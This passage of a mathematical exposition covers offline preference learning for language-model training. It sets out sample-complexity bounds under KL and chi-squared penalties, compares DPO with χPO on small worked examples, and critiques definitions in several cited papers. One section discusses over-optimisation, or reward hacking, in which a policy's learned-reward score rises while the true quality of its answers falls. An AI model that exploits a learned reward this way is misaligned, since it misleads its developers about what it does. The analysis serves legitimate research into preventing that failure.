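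Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, turn this into a guarantee for a pessimistic learner. It fits a reward function to ratings by least squares, subtracts an uncertainty penalty and uses the result in the formula for $\pi_\eta$. For a small enough target $\epsilon$, it reaches a penalised loss of $\epsilon$ after a number of ratings of order

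$$\frac{\eta\,D^2\log N}{\epsilon},$$

up to logarithms. Here $N$ measures the size of the class of candidate reward functions, and $D^2$ measures how well the reference policy covers $\pi_\eta$. In a table with one state, $D^2$ is the sum of the ratios $\pi_\eta(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ over all answers. Earlier analyses needed either $1/\epsilon^2$ ratings or coverage of every policy.

The proof has three steps.

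1. The penalised loss is at most $\eta$ times the average squared error, where the average is taken under some policy between $\pi_\eta$ and the learned one.
2. Pessimistic estimates are all too low. Moving from $\pi_\eta$ towards the learned policy therefore shifts probability away from the answers with the largest errors, and the average squared error falls.
3. The average under $\pi_\eta$ is thus an upper bound, and the data cover $\pi_\eta$.

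The second step fails with plain estimates. When the learner overestimates an answer's reward, that answer gains probability because of the error, so the average squared error can rise along the way. This happened to the three lucky remedies. In a fixed table, however, every answer in the reference policy's range eventually gets enough ratings for the variance formula to apply. Pessimism helps before that point, but plain estimates reach the same rate after it.

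### Coverage that no method can do without

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For $\eta$ above about 2.8 and any coverage coefficient $C$ between 2 and $e^{\eta/4}$, every method needs at least on the order of

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\eta}{\epsilon},\,\frac1{\epsilon^2}\Big\}\,C\log N$$

ratings on some problem whose coefficient is at most $C$, once $\epsilon$ is small enough. The coefficient is the largest ratio between $\pi_\eta$ and the reference policy. As the penalty vanishes, the familiar $1/\epsilon^2$ takes over from $\eta/\epsilon$.

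A two-answer example, simpler than the paper's construction, shows where the factor $C$ comes from. Suppose the reference policy gives one answer with probability $1/C$, and that answer's reward is higher by $\log(C-1)/\eta$. The best policy under the penalty then gives both answers equally often. Only about $n/C$ of the ratings concern the rare answer, so its estimated reward has variance $CV/n$, where $V$ is the variance of a rating, and the penalised loss is about $\eta CV/(8n)$. With $C=100$, $\eta=10$ and $V=1/4$, reducing this loss to 0.001 takes about 31,000 ratings. No other method could estimate the rare answer's reward much more accurately.

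The gap of $\log(C-1)/\eta$ cannot exceed the reward range $R$, so $C$ is at most about $e^{\eta R}$. With $\eta=1$ and $R=1$, coverage can therefore never be much of an obstacle.

For BTL comparisons, Zhao and colleagues state the same $1/\epsilon$ rate, but their definition of coverage contains a mistake. Comparisons cannot detect a constant shift in the error within a state, so the definition allows for one. As printed, however, it allows a different constant for each action, which can cancel every error and so makes every coverage coefficient zero. The theorem would then imply that learning succeeds without data. The obvious repair is to fix one constant per state, such as the average error under the reference policy. That choice makes the reference policy the baseline that pessimistic learning from comparisons always needs.

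### When plain estimates suffice

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the uncertainty penalty. Its learner computes the maximum likelihood rewards and uses them in the formula for $\pi_\eta$. The paper calls this "greedy", but unlike the greedy rule, the learner still answers at random and stays near the reference.

They assume that the true reward function lies between 0 and 1 and belongs to a known finite class of $N$ functions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the penalised loss is at most $\epsilon$ after

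$$6\,\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,\frac{C_{\text{ref}}\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

BTL comparisons. The coefficient $C_{\text{ref}}$ measures how well the data cover pairs of answers from the reference policy, and it is 1 if the reference policy generated both answers in each comparison. (The paper defines it with the observed frequencies, which would make it infinite whenever a possible answer is missing from the dataset. The proof uses the distribution from which the answers were drawn.)

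Since no candidate policy is far from the reference, covering the reference covers them all, up to a factor that is exponential in $\eta$:

| $\eta$ | $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 121 |
| 5 | 1.8 million |
| 10 | 79 billion |

A slightly different argument reduces $e^{2\eta}$ to $e^\eta$. The penalised loss is at most $\eta/2$ times the largest variance of the errors under any policy between $\pi_\eta$ and the learned policy. Each of these variances is at most $e^\eta$ times the variance under the reference policy, which can be estimated directly from comparisons of reference answers.

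Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Another small example shows that some exponential factor is necessary for plain estimates. Suppose $\eta=10$ and the reference policy gives the rarer of two answers with probability $e^{-10}$, or about once in 22,000 answers. The learner considers two possibilities, that both answers are worthless or that the rare one is worth 1. The first is true. After 11,000 comparisons, there is a 37% chance that the rare answer has never appeared. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, and a learner that chooses the wrong one gives the rare answer half the time, for a penalised loss of 0.43. A pessimistic learner would assume that the unseen answer is bad and lose nothing.

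The mistake in this example does not lower the true reward, since both answers are worth 0. If the common answer is worth 1/2, a similar mistake lowers the true reward by 1/4, and the learner remains at risk of making it until it has on the order of $e^{\eta/2}$ comparisons.

The paper is mainly about preferences that no reward function can describe, such as a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The target is then an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats under the penalised objective. Plain estimates again need only on the order of $1/\epsilon$ comparisons, but the constant contains $e^{8\eta}$ and is already about 95,000 at $\eta=1$.

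### Why greedy MLE still fails

These guarantees are consistent with the failure of greedy MLE on the bleach and water answers. Suppose first that the reference policy gives those answers as often as they appear in the 1,000 comparisons, so that the data cover it. The reference policy then recommends bleach 99.95% of the time, and the best policy under the penalty with $\eta=1$ still recommends it 99.9% of the time. A learner can come very close to this best policy, with a tiny penalised loss, and still lose almost a full point of true reward.

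If $\eta=10$, the best policy under the penalty recommends water 86% of the time. But if bleach wins the single comparison with water, the learner almost always recommends bleach, so the original failure returns.

Suppose instead that the reference policy gives all four answers equally often and the dataset is unchanged. The fourth answer never appears in the data, so $C_{\text{ref}}$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

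For any comparison policy $\pi$, the learned policy's shortfall in true reward is at most its penalised loss plus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})/\eta$. If $\pi$ always gives the best answer and the reference policy gives it with probability $1/C$, the second term is $\log C/\eta$. A larger $\eta$ shrinks this term, but the data needed for the guarantee for plain estimates grows exponentially with $\eta$. With $n$ comparisons and rewards between 0 and 1, $\eta$ can be at most about $\log n$, so the bound on the shortfall is only of order $\log C/\log n$. For $C=100$ and a million comparisons, that is 0.33, ignoring constants.

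The term $\log C/\eta$ reflects a real loss, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the reference policy gives the better of two answers 1% of the time. Even a learner who knows both rewards needs $\eta$ to be at least about 26.3 to keep the loss in true reward below 0.1 for every possible gap between them. The factor $e^\eta$ is then at least about 260 billion.

### A penalty that grows with uncertainty

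Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty and propose the chi-squared divergence, which is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\big(C_\pi-1\big),\qquad C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right],$$

for a single prompt. The quantity $C_\pi$ is a coverage coefficient that uses the average ratio instead of the largest one. It controls how much the learner can overestimate a policy's value. If the reward estimate has a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon_n$ on reference answers, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

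$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e(a)|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\,|e(a)|\right]\le\sqrt{C_\pi}\;\epsilon_n .$$

So a penalty on $C_\pi$ is largest for the policies whose values are most uncertain, as a pessimistic penalty should be. But the KL divergence can be small for these policies. If 10% of the probability is moved onto an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times, the KL divergence is only 1.06, while $C_\pi$ is about 10,000.

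The best policy under the chi-squared penalty is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\max\{0,\eta(r(a)-\lambda)\}$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Its ratio to the reference is at most $1+\eta R$. For $\eta=20$ and $R=1$, the bound is 21, compared with 485 million under KL. On the carpet data, the policy learned from plain averages with this penalty recommends the remedies 2.7% of the time at $\eta=20$, versus 90% with the KL penalty. Even at $\eta=100$, it recommends them only 12% of the time.

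Zhao and colleagues prove that with this penalty a learner needs neither pessimistic estimates nor any coverage condition. A number of ratings of order $\eta\log N/\epsilon$ is enough, and no method can do better in general. They measure the loss by the penalised objective, so the result doesn't mean that coverage has stopped mattering for true reward. Converting it as before gives a shortfall of order

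$$\frac{\eta\log N}{n}+\frac{C_\pi}{2\eta}$$

relative to any policy $\pi$. Choosing $\eta$ to balance the terms gives $\sqrt{C_\pi\log N/n}$, the usual rate of a pessimistic method. For $C_\pi=100$ and a million ratings, the square root is 0.01 before the factor $\log N$, where the KL bound gave 0.33.

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form for comparisons, with true reward as the measure. Their bound is of order

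$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner considers and $V_{\max}$ limits the reward differences that those policies imply. It holds for general classes of policies, including neural networks, as long as the class contains the best policy under the penalty. The exponential factor comes from the BTL model and is about 3,000 for the chatbot with rewards between 0 and 4. To get the square root of $C_\pi$, developers have to choose $\eta$ with that coefficient in mind, and they don't know it. If they simply let $\eta$ grow like $\sqrt n$, the bound contains $C_\pi$ itself.

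### One changed line in a training method

χPO achieves this guarantee with a small modification of DPO, which trains a policy without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for $\pi_\eta$. If a policy $\pi$ is the $\pi_\eta$ of some reward function, that function equals $\frac1\eta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt, so DPO puts this expression into the BTL likelihood and fits the policy directly. χPO replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and limits how much the resulting values can differ between the two answers. The added $z$ corresponds to the chi-squared penalty.

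To compare the two methods, Huang and colleagues use one prompt with four answers. With 10,000 comparisons, the example looks like this:

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Reward in the other candidate function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 in 20,000 | 0 | 1 |
| D | almost 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Neither B nor C appears in the data with a probability of 13.5%. Both reward functions then fit equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. It has no way to find answer B, but it should at least do about as well as always giving answer A, which the data cover. A direct calculation for this case gives the following losses relative to A:

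| $\eta$ | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 18.4 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| 9.2 | 0.010 | 0.028 |

At $\eta=100$, DPO almost always gives answer C, which nobody has judged, so it lowers the probability of both answers in the dataset. Huang and colleagues point out that practitioners have seen DPO lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers, and the example offers one explanation.

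The last row contradicts their claim that no penalty works well for DPO here. With $\eta=\log n$, DPO's loss is about $1/\sqrt n$, the same order as the bound they derive for χPO in this example. They refer to a more elaborate construction in their appendix for a failure at every $\eta$. The four answers alone show only that χPO tolerates a wide range of weak penalties and DPO does not.

### Over-optimisation of learned rewards

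Practitioners call the failure in the first row over-optimisation or reward hacking. As training continues, the policy's score under the learned reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. Huang and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues, first released in 2022, both for this pattern and for the observation that a KL penalty does not amount to pessimism. Huang and colleagues ask whether the cause is missing information or a poor algorithm, and their theorem supports the latter for well-covered answers. The theorem does not help a learner find an excellent answer that is missing from the data, such as B. Collecting new judgements during training can, and Huang and colleagues note that this also reduces over-optimisation, though it is expensive.

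The exponential factors matter in practice because developers use large values of $\eta$. Li and Yan report that the best value of $1/\eta$ for InstructGPT was around 0.01 to 0.02, so $\eta$ was between 50 and 100. Even if InstructGPT's rewards had varied by only 1 point, the bound $e^{\eta R}$ would have been at least $5\times10^{21}$, which is too large to guarantee useful coverage. However, the formula describes the exact optimum, and a developer who stops training early gets a policy closer to the reference.

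The exponential factor also appears in online learning. Li and Yan test the optimistic method that keeps comparing poor answers with each other. Their example has three answers, worth 1, 0 and 0, which the reference policy gives equally often. With probability at least 16%, the method's penalised loss stays at 1/2 or more for up to $e^{\eta R}/2$ rounds.

Simulations have mostly tested easy settings. Wu and colleagues compared plain estimates with optimistic ones in online learning, using six actions and a reward that was linear in the features. Both converged at similar rates, though the plain estimates had slightly more cumulative loss. They set $\eta=1$, where no policy can differ from the reference by more than a factor of 2.7, so neither approach could easily fail.

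Zhao and colleagues tested their offline methods on two-armed bandits taken from their own lower-bound proofs, averaging over 100 trials. The penalised loss fell roughly like $1/n$ under both the KL and chi-squared penalties, and the reference policy's coverage affected it only under KL. They then used MNIST images of handwritten digits with two reference policies, one that chose digits uniformly and one that did so half the time and otherwise answered "0". The two cases differed considerably under KL at small sample sizes. The difference faded as the data grew, and it faded much sooner under chi-squared.

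Those results agree with the theory, but the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, so changing that policy also changes the objective, and the two curves track progress towards different targets. All the results measure penalised loss, so they do not show how much true reward is lost by using either penalty.
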